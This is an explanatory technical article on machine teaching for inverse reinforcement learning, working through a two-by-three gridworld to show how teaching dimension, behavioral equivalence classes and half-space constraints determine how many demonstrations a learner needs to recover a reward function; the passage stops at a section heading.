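# How many demonstrations it takes to teach a reward function: teaching dimension and minimal teaching sets for inverse reinforcement learning

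## What does it mean to teach a reward function by demonstration?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function, or what the agent is trying to achieve, from its behavior. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and most research since then has used whatever demonstrations were available. A smaller body of work is about how few demonstrations a teacher needs if the teacher already knows the reward and can choose which behavior to show. Goldman and Kearns (1992) had already posed this question precisely in *On the Complexity of Teaching* for simpler problems, where the learner has to learn a yes-or-no rule. They called the answer the teaching dimension.

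Demonstrations take somebody's time, so it is useful to need few of them. The minimum number also measures how hard a task is to convey, whoever picks the examples. The problem is also linked to AI alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes value alignment as a game in which a person and a robot both earn the person's reward, but the robot does not know at the start what that reward is.

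### Acting for a reward

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of reaching each state after taking a given action in the current state. "Markov" means these chances depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an example small enough to check by hand, a grid of two rows and three columns:

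| terminal (white) | grey | white |
|---|---|---|
| white | white | white |

The agent can move up, down, left or right. Every move succeeds, except that a move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The episode ends when the agent reaches the top left cell, which is also white, and the agent collects that cell's white reward once, on arrival.

A discount factor γ, here 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The reward of the starting cell counts in full, the next is multiplied by 0.9, the one after that by 0.81, and so on. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected discounted sum of rewards the agent collects by following it from there. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. An optimal policy always takes an action whose value is at least as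 high as any other action's.

Suppose the reward is −1 in each white cell and −4 in the grey cell. An agent in the top right cell can take the shortcut through the grey cell, for a total of −1 − 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 1 = −5.41. It can also go down, left, left and up, through white cells only, for a total of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561), or about −4.10, so the detour is better. If the reward in the grey cell is only −2, the shortcut totals −3.61 and becomes the better route.

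### Rewards as weights on features

In reinforcement learning, the agent has the rewards and looks for a policy. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, address the inverse problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The main difficulty they identify, which they call degeneracy, is that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. In the grid, an agent with a penalty of 4 for grey cells takes exactly the same paths as one with a penalty of 40. Doubling every reward also leaves the optimal behavior unchanged, and a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior.

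Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, narrowed the search by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their motivating case is driving, where a person can show what good driving looks like but would struggle to write down how much each consideration should count against the others. With d features φ₁, …, φ_d the reward of a state is

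R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s) = w · φ(s),

and the d numbers in w are the reward weights. The grid has d = 2: one feature equals 1 on white cells and 0 elsewhere, the other equals 1 on the grey cell and 0 elsewhere. The costs above correspond to w = (−1, −4).

Brown and Niekum say that the assumption is not restrictive, because a feature can be any function of the state, even a very non-linear one. That is true, but some of the difficulty then lies in choosing features that capture what matters, and the teacher and the learner have to share them. One feature per state would fit any reward on a finite set of states, but d would then be as large as the number of states.

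Linearity pays off when it comes to values. Define the feature counts μ^π(s, a) as the expected discounted sum of each feature, starting in state s with action a and following π afterwards:

μ^π(s, a) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …].

The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the sum, and

Q^π(s, a) = w · μ^π(s, a).

For the top right cell, going down and following the detour gives feature counts of (4.0951, 0). Going left through the grey cell gives (1.81, 0.9). The dot product of each with w = (−1, −4) is the corresponding value computed earlier. The grid, the discount factor and the policy determine the feature counts, so once these are fixed, w is the only unknown. A comparison between two actions is then a linear inequality in w, which is why the problem can be studied geometrically.

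Here are the feature counts along the optimal path from every cell where an episode can begin, for w = (−1, −4):

| Start | Optimal moves | White count | Grey count |
|---|---|---|---|
| top middle (grey) | left | 0.9 | 1 |
| top right | down, left, left, up | 4.0951 | 0 |
| bottom left | up | 1.9 | 0 |
| bottom middle | left, up | 2.71 | 0 |
| bottom right | left, left, up | 3.439 | 0 |

### A teacher who picks the data

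A machine learner normally works with whatever data it gets. In machine teaching, as described in *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018), a teacher who knows the target designs a training set that will lead the learner to it, and the learner receives only that data.

Their first example shows how much this can reduce the number of examples needed. A learner has to locate a threshold between 0 and 1, to within 0.001, from points labeled "negative" below the threshold and "positive" at or above it. With points drawn at random, the learner needs on the order of 1,000, since n random points leave gaps of roughly 1/n. A learner that chooses which points to have labeled can halve the remaining interval each time, so it needs about 10. A teacher needs only two, a negative point just below the threshold and a positive point just above it, no more than 0.001 apart. For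 ten times the precision, the teacher still needs only two points, placed closer together.

Teachers often can't hand over what they know directly, so they have to teach it through examples. Zhu and colleagues describe a geologist who knows how to classify rocks but can convey that knowledge to a student only by picking good samples. The teacher may also be hostile. An attacker who plants misleading emails to shift a spam filter's threshold is solving the same problem of choosing examples to produce a particular result in the learner.

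The theory assumes a teacher who knows the reward weights w and can calculate with them. A person who demonstrates driving because they cannot write w down is a much weaker teacher. They would need at least the minimum number of demonstrations, but that minimum is a poor estimate of the number they would need in practice.

Goldman and Kearns work with concepts, meaning rules that label every instance positive or negative, and with a concept class, the set of rules that the learner considers possible. A teaching set for a concept c (they say "teaching sequence") is a collection of labeled examples that c fits and no other concept in the class fits. The teaching dimension of c is the size of its smallest teaching set. For a whole class C, the hardest concept sets the figure:

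TD(C) = max over c in C of (min |T| over all teaching sets T for c).

Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, illustrate this with thresholds on the integers from 1 to 10. Each rule labels the integers at or above its threshold positive and the rest negative. There are eleven rules, with thresholds from 1 to 11, and threshold 11 makes every integer negative. To teach threshold 9, the teacher shows that 8 is negative and 9 is positive, which rules out every other threshold. Thresholds 1 and 11 need only one example each, because if 1 is positive then every integer is, and if 10 is negative then every integer is. The teaching dimension of the class is 2, the largest number of examples that any of its rules needs.

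Other classes require many more examples. Take n points, and let the possible concepts be the n sets that contain exactly one point, plus the empty set. A single positive example teaches any of the one-point sets. The empty set has no positive examples, and each negative example rules out only one other concept. For example, learning that the third point is outside the set eliminates only the set containing just that point. The teacher therefore has to show all n points to teach the empty set. Goldman and Kearns prove that no class can have a teaching dimension above the number of its concepts minus one, and this class, with n + 1 concepts, reaches that maximum. Without the empty set, its teaching dimension would be 1. Anyone giving a figure for "how many examples" therefore needs to say whether it describes one target or the worst target in a class.

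The definition also requires the teaching set to work for every learner that stays consistent with the data. Goldman and Kearns included this requirement to prevent collusion. Without it, the teacher and learner could agree beforehand that showing the third point stands for the third concept, and one example would always be enough. The corresponding model is the version-space learner, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the examples so far and may end up using any of them.

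### The problem for rewards

No set of demonstrations singles out one w, because twice w fits the same demonstrations equally well. The definition is therefore useless for rewards if applied word for word. Brown and Niekum instead require only that the learner end up with a reward whose optimal policy does about as well as the teacher's, judged by the teacher's reward. Abbeel and Ng had used the same criterion for learning without a teacher, where the learner can perform close to the expert's level even if it never recovers the expert's reward.

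Write w* for the true weights, D for the set of demonstrations, ŵ for the weights that the learner infers from D, and π* and π̂ for the optimal policies under w* and ŵ. Let μ^π, without a state or action, stand for the feature counts of a policy averaged over the possible starting states. The teaching problem is then

minimize |D| subject to w* · (μ^π* − μ^π̂) ≤ ε.

The left side of the inequality is the value the learner's policy loses under the true reward, and ε is the largest loss the teacher will tolerate. Setting ε = 0 requires the learner's policy to be optimal.

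If w* = (−1, −4) in the grid and the learner settles on ŵ = (−1, −2), its weight for the grey cell is half the true value. Its policy still matches the teacher's except in the top right cell, where it takes the shortcut and scores −5.41 instead of −4.10, a loss of about 1.31. If episodes begin equally often in each of the five non-terminal cells, the average loss is about 0.26. A teacher with ε = 0.3 can stop there, but one with ε = 0.2 has to show more. The criterion depends on this loss, not on the numerical error in the weights. When ε = 0, weights count as the same if they belong to the same behavioral equivalence class, the set of all weights under which a given policy is optimal.

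Brown and Niekum let |D| count either state-action pairs, each of the form "in this state, do this", or whole trajectories. They add that some demonstrations could count for more than others if they are more expensive or more dangerous. In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) count trajectories and pool the state-action pairs from all of them before drawing any inference.

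The two counts can differ widely. The path from the top right cell is one trajectory but four pairs. A teacher who can show isolated pairs can pick only the informative ones, whereas a full run includes every step, whether or not the learner needs it. Those extra steps don't raise the count when demonstrations are counted in trajectories. Full runs also give the teacher less control, because the teacher chooses only where to start and the optimal policy determines the rest. No optimal path in the grid enters the grey cell from outside, so a teacher who had to start in a white cell could never show what to do in the grey one.

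Walsh and Goschin (2012), in *Dynamic Teaching in Sequential Decision Making Environments*, make a similar point with billiards. Strong players set up their next shot so well that it is nearly always easy, so someone who watches only strong players will rarely see a hard shot. Walsh and Goschin therefore let the teacher depart from the optimal policy, which suits their purpose of teaching how an environment works. But a deliberate departure would mislead a reward learner that assumes every demonstrated action is optimal.

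Even among optimal demonstrations of similar length, how much one reveals about the reward depends heavily on where it starts. Cakmak and Lopes illustrate this with a small road map on which the agent prefers shaded roads on its way to a target. Each path to the target counts as one demonstration. The path from one start shows that the agent will take a longer route for shade, the path from another shows only a preference about road length, and the path from a third reveals nothing.

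### The count belongs to a learner

All of these numbers depend on the learner as well as the reward. Zhu and colleagues show this with a learner that fits a line y = θx through the origin. If the target is θ = 1 and the teacher shows the single point (1, 1), ordinary least squares learns θ = 1. Ridge regression, which pulls its estimate toward zero, learns ½ from the same point if its penalty λ is 1. The teacher can still succeed with one example by showing (1, 2) instead, but a ridge learner with λ = 2 would learn ⅔ from that point.

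The difference is larger for thresholds on a continuous line. Liu and Zhu point out that the teaching dimension for a version-space learner is infinite there, because any finite set of examples leaves an interval of candidate thresholds. A support vector machine places its boundary midway between the closest examples with opposite labels, so two points at equal distances on either side of the target teach it exactly. Liu and Zhu therefore define teaching dimension relative to the learner, with TD(h*, A) being the size of the smallest training set from which algorithm A returns only the target h*.

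Brown and Niekum assume a learner that treats a demonstrated action a in state s as a guarantee that a is at least as good there as every alternative. They prove that three standard families of algorithm (Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, policy matching and maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning) behave this way when they assume error-free demonstrations. Other learners would need a different number of demonstrations. *Optimally Teaching a Linear Behavior Cloning Agent* (2023) studies a learner that copies a linear policy directly, without inferring a reward. A learner that knows it has a teacher can need fewer examples. Walsh and Goschin explain that, in the example of the one-point sets and the empty set, one negative example is then enough to teach the empty set, because a teacher with a one-point set in mind would have shown its point. By contrast, a learner that expects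 noisy demonstrations treats a demonstrated action as merely more likely than the alternatives, so no finite number of demonstrations rules out any weights completely.

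## When do two reward functions count as the same?

A teacher who tolerates no loss has to know which rewards lead to the same behavior. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) gives the example of an agent that moves from A to B, which could be because it likes B or because it dislikes A. More data does not always show which explanation is right, since even perfect information about optimal behavior does not identify the reward (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch).

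### Changes that behavior cannot reveal

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the ranking of policies does not change. If every reward is zero, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, so a teacher cannot rule out this reward function by showing more demonstrations.

Adding a constant c to the reward of every state does not change how policies rank in a continuing task (one that never ends), because it adds c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy. In a task that ends, it changes how much the agent gains or loses by taking longer. Adding 2 to every cell of the grid turns the weights (−1, −4) into (1, −2). White cells now give a positive reward, and an agent that bumps into a wall forever collects 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so it has no reason to finish. Subtracting 1 instead gives (−2, −5), which favours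 shorter routes. From the top right cell, the shortcut through the grey cell now totals −8.12 and the detour −8.19, so the agent takes the shortcut.

Potential shaping is a more general change. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions come to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

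and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All policies lose the same amount from a given start, so the best one is still the best. If the path ends, the potential of the last state is left over as well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore define potentials to be zero at terminal states. A constant shift is just shaping with the same potential everywhere, which explains why it is safe only when there is no terminal state.

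*Policy invariance under reward transformations* showed that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to a reward function other than positive scaling and shaping may lead to suboptimal policies. Many more rewards are interchangeable for a learner that knows its environment. For example, the weights (−1, −4) and (−1, −40) produce the same paths in the grid, even though neither scaling nor shaping turns one into the other.

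Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes to a reward function preserve the optimal actions in a fixed environment. Any function Ψ on the states can serve as the new optimal values. For each action that was optimal in state s, the new reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must equal Ψ(s). For every other action, this sum must be less than Ψ(s). These conditions leave a great deal of freedom if each action in each state can have its own reward, but requiring the reward to depend only on features removes much of this freedom. In the grid, for example, shaping would have to give the terminal white cell a different reward from the other white cells, which is impossible if the reward depends only on color.

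### From optimal behavior to inequalities

In symbols, the behavioral equivalence class of a policy π is

BEC(π) = {w : π is optimal for the reward R(s) = w · φ(s)}.

Ng and Russell worked out what this set looks like in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, set out the proof in steps. It begins with the fact that π is optimal exactly when no single deviation from it pays:

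Q^π(s, π(s)) ≥ Q^π(s, b) for every state s and action b.

No single deviation improves on an optimal policy. Conversely, if no single deviation improves on a policy π, then π is optimal, because its values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, V(s) = max over a of [R(s) + γE V(s′)]. For γ below 1, the only solution to that equation is the optimal values.

Now write a for π(s) and replace each action value by w · μ^π. The condition becomes

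w · (μ^π(s, a) − μ^π(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every s and b.

After the deviation b, the agent goes back to following π, the policy under test, so the feature counts don't depend on w and each comparison is linear in w. If the agent instead followed the best policy for each w, the counts would change with w and the argument would fail.

Each inequality is a half-space constraint, which keeps the weights on one side of a plane through the origin. The behavioral equivalence class is the intersection of these half-spaces. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S|(|A| − 1) of them, not counting the comparison of each action with itself. If two sets of weights satisfy every inequality, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The class is therefore a convex cone, and the average of two acceptable rewards is also acceptable.

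With one feature per state, the same inequalities become (T_π − T_b)(I − γT_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action b. Here R is the vector of state rewards, T_π is the transition matrix under π, and T_b is the transition matrix for always taking b. The inverse matrix equals I + γT_π + γ²T_π² + …, so its entries are the expected discounted visits to each state, which are the feature counts in this case.

### The grid's fifteen comparisons

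Let w₀ be the white weight and w₁ the grey one. In each of the five grid cells where the agent has a choice, the teacher's move has three alternatives, which gives fifteen inequalities. For each inequality, the table lists the difference between the teacher's feature counts and those of the alternative.

| Cell | Teacher's move | Alternative | Difference (white, grey) | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
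| top right | down | left, into the grey cell | (2.2851, −0.9) | 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| bottom middle | left | up, into the grey cell | (0.9, −0.9) | w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| top middle (grey) | left | up, staying in place | (0.09, −0.9) | 0.1w₀ ≥ w₁ |
| all five | as before | the twelve other moves | (negative, 0) | w₀ ≤ 0 |

The first row compares the detour with the shortcut. In full, the detour is at least as good when

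w₀ + γw₀ + γ²w₀ + γ³w₀ + γ⁴w₀ ≥ w₀ + γw₁ + γ²w₀.

Cancelling common terms and dividing by γ leaves (1 + γ² + γ³)w₀ ≥ w₁. For γ = 0.9, the coefficient of w₀ is 1 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.539.

The twelve moves in the last row delay the end of the episode without changing how much grey the agent collects. For instance, staying against a wall in the bottom left cell raises the white count from 1.9 to 2.71. The teacher's move is at least as good as these moves only if extra white cells add no reward, so w₀ ≤ 0.

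Most of the fifteen are redundant constraints, meaning that the others already imply them and dropping them changes nothing. Once w₀ is zero or negative, 2.539w₀ is no larger than w₀, which is no larger than 0.1w₀. Weights that satisfy the first row therefore satisfy the second and third as well. Two constraints remain, the same two that Brown and Niekum obtain:

2.539w₀ ≥ w₁ and w₀ ≤ 0.

The true weights (−1, −4) satisfy both inequalities. The weights (−1, −2) satisfy the second but not the first, which requires the grey cell's reward to be at most −2.539 when a white cell's reward is −1. The first inequality comes from the top right cell, where a learner with weights (−1, −2) takes the shortcut. In the plane of the two weights, the class is a wedge about 21.5 degrees wide, or 6% of all directions.

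### Why the learner can be wrong about the reward and lose nothing

If the learner's weights satisfy every inequality strictly, the teacher's action in each cell is better than every alternative. The teacher's policy is then the only optimal one under those weights, so a learner that plans with them will find it. The two policies have the same feature counts, so the loss w* · (μ^π* − μ^π̂) is zero. For example, a learner with the weights (−1, −40) exaggerates the penalty for grey tenfold, but its loss in this environment is still zero.

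Brown and Niekum state the result more broadly, claiming that any weights in the class give zero loss provided that the reward is not the same in every state. This can fail at the edges of the cone, where some inequality holds with equality. For example, the weights (0, −1) satisfy both of the grid's constraints and give a reward that is not constant. White cells have zero reward under these weights, so an agent that never finishes does as well as one that goes straight to the terminal cell. Under the true reward, never finishing gives a return of −10 from the bottom left cell, while finishing gives −1.9.

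The size of the loss depends on how the learner breaks ties. Brown and Niekum assume that a stochastic optimal policy gives tied actions equal probability. A learner that does this with (0, −1) wanders around the white cells and loses about 4.3 on average over the five starting cells. With the weights (−1, −2), which are outside the class, it loses only 0.26.

The edges of the cone matter because a learner that uses linear programming may land on one every time, although a learner that picks weights at random from the cone will almost never do so. Choi and Kim describe a version of Ng and Russell's method that maximizes the total gap between the expert's actions and the alternatives, minus a penalty on the size of the rewards. For the grid, we limit each weight to between −1 and 1 and set the penalty to λ times the sum of the absolute rewards of the six cells. The limits on the weights cut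 the cone down to a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (0, −1) and about (−0.39, −1), all of which are on the boundary of the cone. A linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner. If λ is below about 2.0, the program returns (−0.39, −1), where the shortcut ties with the detour. Between about 2.0 and 2.7 it returns (0, −1), and above that it returns (0, 0).

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) face a similar problem in continuing tasks. They require rewards to be non-negative and to sum to one, which rules out both rescaling and the zero reward. The constant reward still meets these constraints, so a solver may return it. One of their remedies penalizes rewards that make actions no demonstrator took look optimal, which pushes the solution toward the interior of the feasible set.

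### Strict inequalities

*On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) avoids the edges by definition. It requires some reward, scaled so that its absolute values sum to 1, under which the policy beats every alternative by a positive margin. With the grid's two weights scaled the same way, the largest possible margin is about 0.14, at roughly (−0.24, −0.76). The penalty for grey is then about 3.2 times the penalty for white, which puts these weights well inside the wedge.

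They want a margin because their learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from samples. When the best available margin is zero, a tiny error in the estimates can make the observed policy impossible to explain. The number of samples in their guarantee grows with the inverse square of the margin. In the experiments in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees* (2021), the margin also had a significant effect on how many samples the learner needed.

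Because zero weights always fit, a literal version-space learner has no teaching set, however many demonstrations it gets. Brown and Niekum assume that the learner will not choose a degenerate reward when a better one is available, which they say holds for all standard methods. The count guarantees zero loss only if that assumption covers edge weights such as (0, −1) as well as constant rewards, or if the learner breaks ties in the teacher's favor.

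Skalse and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which two rewards are equivalent only if they have the same optimal actions in every state. In the grid, the rewards equivalent to (−1, −4) in this sense form the wedge without its edges. This set excludes zero and (0, −1), although both belong to the behavioral equivalence class of the teacher's policy.

### When the teacher is indifferent

Strictness also causes trouble when the teacher has two equally good actions. Suppose the true weights were (−1, −2.539), so that the shortcut and the detour tie. A teacher who always takes the detour produces the same wedge as before, but one whose policy uses both routes supplies the inequality in both directions, which gives 2.539w₀ = w₁. The wedge then shrinks to a half-line, and every non-zero reward on it is the true one up to scale.

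Ties are less informative when there are more features. With d = 3, one such equation still leaves a region of a plane that contains infinitely many directions. The region has zero volume, but as Brown and Niekum point out, zero volume does not mean the learner is certain of the reward.

No weights can make a policy strictly optimal if it uses two tied actions. Komanduru and Honorio treat each difference in feature counts as a point and classify problems by where the origin lies relative to the convex hull of those points, the smallest convex region containing them all. In the original grid, the origin is outside the hull, so some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. For the indifferent teacher, two of the points are exact opposites, which puts the origin between them on the hull's boundary. Non-zero rewards still explain the policy, but always with a tie. Komanduru and Honorio exclude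 such problems because the learner would need infinitely many samples to solve them. The equivalence of Skalse and colleagues is a better fit for a teacher who is truly indifferent, because it requires the tied actions to be equally good and all others to be strictly worse.

If the origin is in the interior of the hull, only the zero reward explains the policy. For example, an agent in the grid might go down from the top right cell and left along the bottom row, but turn up through the grey cell from the bottom middle. The white route from the bottom middle is just as short, so choosing grey there requires w₁ ≥ w₀. Finishing at all requires w₀ ≤ 0. From the top right, the agent takes a longer route that still passes through grey, which makes sense only if delaying the grey cell is worth the extra steps, and that requires w₁ ≤ 9.1w₀. Only zero weights satisfy all three conditions. *How does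 Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) proves a similar result for tasks with a fixed number of steps and linear features. A teacher whose reward is a weighted sum of the shared features can never behave this way, but a person who cares about something other than color might.

### Equivalence depends on the environment

A behavioral equivalence class is defined for one environment and one discount factor. With γ = 0.9, the weights (−1, −2.6) and (−1, −4) produce identical behavior in the grid, so demonstrations cannot distinguish the two rewards. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1 + γ² + γ³ rises to 2.95, and a learner with (−1, −2.6) takes the shortcut while one with (−1, −4) still goes around. Skalse and colleagues show that even small changes to how actions work can leave a learned reward with no guarantee.

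## What does one demonstration tell the learner?

The behavioral equivalence class depends on the teacher's choice in every state, but a demonstration shows that choice in only a few states. What a learner can infer depends on which other actions the teacher could have taken and what the learner thinks they would have led to.

### One inequality for each rejected action

To work out what a set of demonstrations D reveals, Cakmak and Lopes keep only the half-space constraints for the states it shows, and Brown and Niekum use the same formula:

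w · (μ^π(s, a) − μ^π(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every pair (s, a) in D and every action b.

A run through n different states gives n(|A| − 1) of these inequalities, one for each rejected action, and many may be redundant.

In the top right cell of the grid, the teacher goes down and so rejects left, up and right. Rejecting left gives 2.539w₀ ≥ w₁. Rejecting up and right, which both waste a move against a wall, gives w₀ ≤ 0. These two constraints define the whole class, so according to the formula, a single state-action pair is enough to teach this reward.

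Other starting cells are less useful. The table shows the formula's result for a full run from each cell and the share of all possible directions for w that satisfies the constraints.

| Start | Steps in the run | Inequalities | Constraints that remain after dropping redundant ones | Share of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bottom left | 1 | 3 | w₀ ≤ 0 | 50% |
| top middle (grey) | 1 | 3 | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 0.1w₀ | 23% |
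| bottom middle | 2 | 6 | w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | 12.5% |
| bottom right | 3 | 9 | w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | 12.5% |
| top right | 4 | 12 | w₀ ≤ 0, w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 6% |

From the bottom left cell, the teacher steps straight into the terminal cell. This shows that lingering on white cells is not worthwhile, but the formula gives no information about grey. From the bottom right, the teacher passes through the bottom middle cell and could have turned up through grey there without lengthening the path. The learner can tell that grey is no better than white, but the two could still be equally bad. Brown and Niekum give a run with the same constraints as an example of a demonstration that is not maximally informative. A learner that has seen it may settle on the weights (−1, −2) and take the shortcut from the top right.

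Longer demonstrations are not necessarily more informative. Starting from the bottom right instead of the bottom middle adds three inequalities, all redundant. The top right start is useful because avoiding grey there takes two extra steps, so choosing to go around puts a lower limit on how bad grey must be. Cakmak and Lopes found the same pattern on a larger map with two kinds of terrain. Their algorithm started its demonstration where the long route and the short one over worse terrain were almost equally good.

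### What happens after a rejected action?

Brown and Niekum consider learners that enforce Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) for every demonstrated pair (s, a) and every alternative action b. They call this condition the "halfspace assumption". The three families of learners arrive at it in different ways.

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates it according to how likely each demonstrated action would be under that reward:

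P(a | s, w) = exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ*(s, b)).

The rationality parameter β controls how reliably the teacher picks the best action. As β goes to infinity, the probability of the demonstrated action a goes to zero under any reward that gives another action a higher value, so the learner discards those rewards. Maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning uses the same expression but returns the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. Policy matching looks for a reward whose optimal policy resembles the demonstrated one. Brown and Niekum rely on an earlier proof that policy matching has the same solutions as the Bayesian method.

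In these learners, Q* is the optimal value under whichever reward the learner is testing, so the learner assumes that the agent would do the best thing for that reward after a rejected action. In the half-space formula, the agent instead goes back to the teacher's policy. Brown and Niekum treat the two conditions as equivalent, and they are if the teacher has shown what to do in every state. But a learner that has seen only part of the policy cannot calculate μ^π(s, b), because it doesn't know what the teacher would do after b.

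The difference shows up in the grid if the teacher demonstrates only "down" in the top right cell. The formula leaves exactly the right class, but consider the weights w = (1, 0), which reward white cells and make grey neutral. The best plan under these weights is to stay on non-terminal white cells forever, which is worth 10. Here are the values of the four actions for a learner that is testing w = (1, 0):

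| First action in the top right | Best continuation under w = (1, 0) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| down | stay on white cells | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 |
| up | stay on white cells | 10 |
| right | stay on white cells | 10 |
| left | return to white from the grey cell | 1 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 10) = 9.1 |

Under the weights (1, 0), no action is better than moving down, so these weights pass the learner's test. They violate w₀ ≤ 0, so the formula wrongly rules them out. This error matters because an agent with these weights never tries to reach the terminal cell. Under the true weights (−1, −4), its average loss over the five starting cells is about 7.2, compared with 0.26 for an agent with weights (−1, −2).

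Many other weights pass in the same way. Whenever w₀ is positive and w₁ is no larger than w₀, going down is at least as good as anything else. Together with the true class, these weights make up 43% of all directions, while the formula leaves only 6%.

This example depends on ties. A maximum likelihood learner with a very large β would avoid (1, 0), because a teacher with those weights would choose down only a third of the time, while a teacher with the true weights would nearly always choose it. A Bayesian learner would lower the probability of (1, 0), but not to zero. If it started with every direction equally likely, it would end with about two thirds of its probability on rewards that keep the agent away from the terminal cell.

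Requiring the demonstrated action to be strictly better would fix the problem in this grid, but not in every environment. *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners* (Lopes and Melo, 2019) describes an environment with five states and two actions, *a* and *b*. From state 1, *a* leads to state 2 and *b* leads to state 3. From state 2, *a* leads to state 4 and *b* leads to state 5. Once the agent reaches state 3, 4 or 5, it stays there. The true reward is 1 in state 3, 2 in state 5 and 0 elsewhere, so with γ = 0.9 the teacher chooses *a* in state 1 and *b* in state 2.

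Suppose the learner sees only the choice of a in state 1, and considers a reward of 2 in state 4 and 0 in state 5, with the other states unchanged. It would expect to continue to state 4 after a, so a would be worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2, compared with 9 for b. This reward explains the demonstration because it makes a strictly better than b. The formula rules it out only by using the teacher's choice in state 2, which the learner has not seen. A learner that adopted this reward would go to state 4 and earn nothing under the true reward.

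Lopes and Melo criticize earlier work on teaching for building constraints that require the learner to know the teacher's policy, which they say is often unrealistic. Their learner first finds the value of each state, then works out the reward in each state from those values. When the reward depends only on the current state, comparing two actions means comparing the expected values of the states they lead to. For example, "down" in the top right cell would mean that the bottom right cell is worth more than both the grey cell and the top right cell. These comparisons give constraints that are linear in the state values and use only the demonstrated pairs. The method suits rewards that can differ freely from state to state. If all white cells must have the same reward, as in the grid, the possible state values are harder to describe, because they depend on which action is best in each state.

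### Why complete runs are safer than isolated steps

The full run from the top right lets the learner discard the weights (1, 0), because they would make one of the teacher's actions suboptimal. In the bottom left cell, the teacher goes up into the terminal cell, which is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 under these weights, while staying put is worth 10.

The same holds for any complete run in an environment where every action has a certain outcome. If some weights w pass the learner's test at every step, then the teacher's run is an optimal plan under w from each state along it. The demonstrated action's optimal value under w is therefore equal to the value that the formula gives it. After a rejected action b, the learner assumes the best continuation under w, which is worth at least as much as the teacher's continuation. In symbols,

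w · μ^π(s, a) = Q*(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, b) ≥ w · μ^π(s, b).

So any weights that pass the learner's test also satisfy the formula. When the formula leaves exactly the behavioral equivalence class, the learner is left with that class too. This does not carry over to runs that the teacher cuts short, or to environments where the same action can lead to different states, because a run may then leave out states that the teacher's policy could have reached.

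For the grid, the difference changes the minimum number of state-action pairs but not the minimum number of runs, which is one either way. The formula gives a minimum of one pair, but a learner that accepts ties needs two. The teacher has to show "down" in the top right to rule out the weights (−1, −2), which fit the teacher's choice in every other cell. Adding "up" in the bottom left rules out every remaining reward outside the class. The practical effect may be small when the teaching set contains many pairs. Brown and Niekum taught with isolated pairs in random grids and found almost no loss.

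The formula can also wrongly keep weights that the learner would discard. After a run from the bottom left, the formula leaves half of all directions, including (−1, 1). But a learner testing (−1, 1) would find that going right, then up into the grey cell, and staying there is much better than going up. This plan is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2, compared with −1.9 for ending the episode. The formula doesn't account for this plan because the teacher's policy always leaves the grey cell at once. The learner's test requires both weights to be zero or negative, which leaves 25% of directions.

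Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study a learner that sees the teacher only in the states the teacher visits. For a reward to count as compatible under their definition, the teacher's policy only has to earn the highest possible return from the initial states, whereas an older definition requires it to be optimal in every state. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, they prove that their condition is equivalent to requiring the teacher's action in each visited state to be at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent would do in the unvisited states. The half-space formula covers only the case where the agent follows the teacher's policy in those unvisited states.

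By this standard, a teacher may need to teach much less. If every episode in the grid begins in the bottom left cell, the single step up is enough, provided the learner avoids the edges where actions tie. The learner would not know how to behave in the top right cell, but it would never go there. If episodes can also begin in the top right, the teacher must also rule out the shortcut.

### People consider different alternatives

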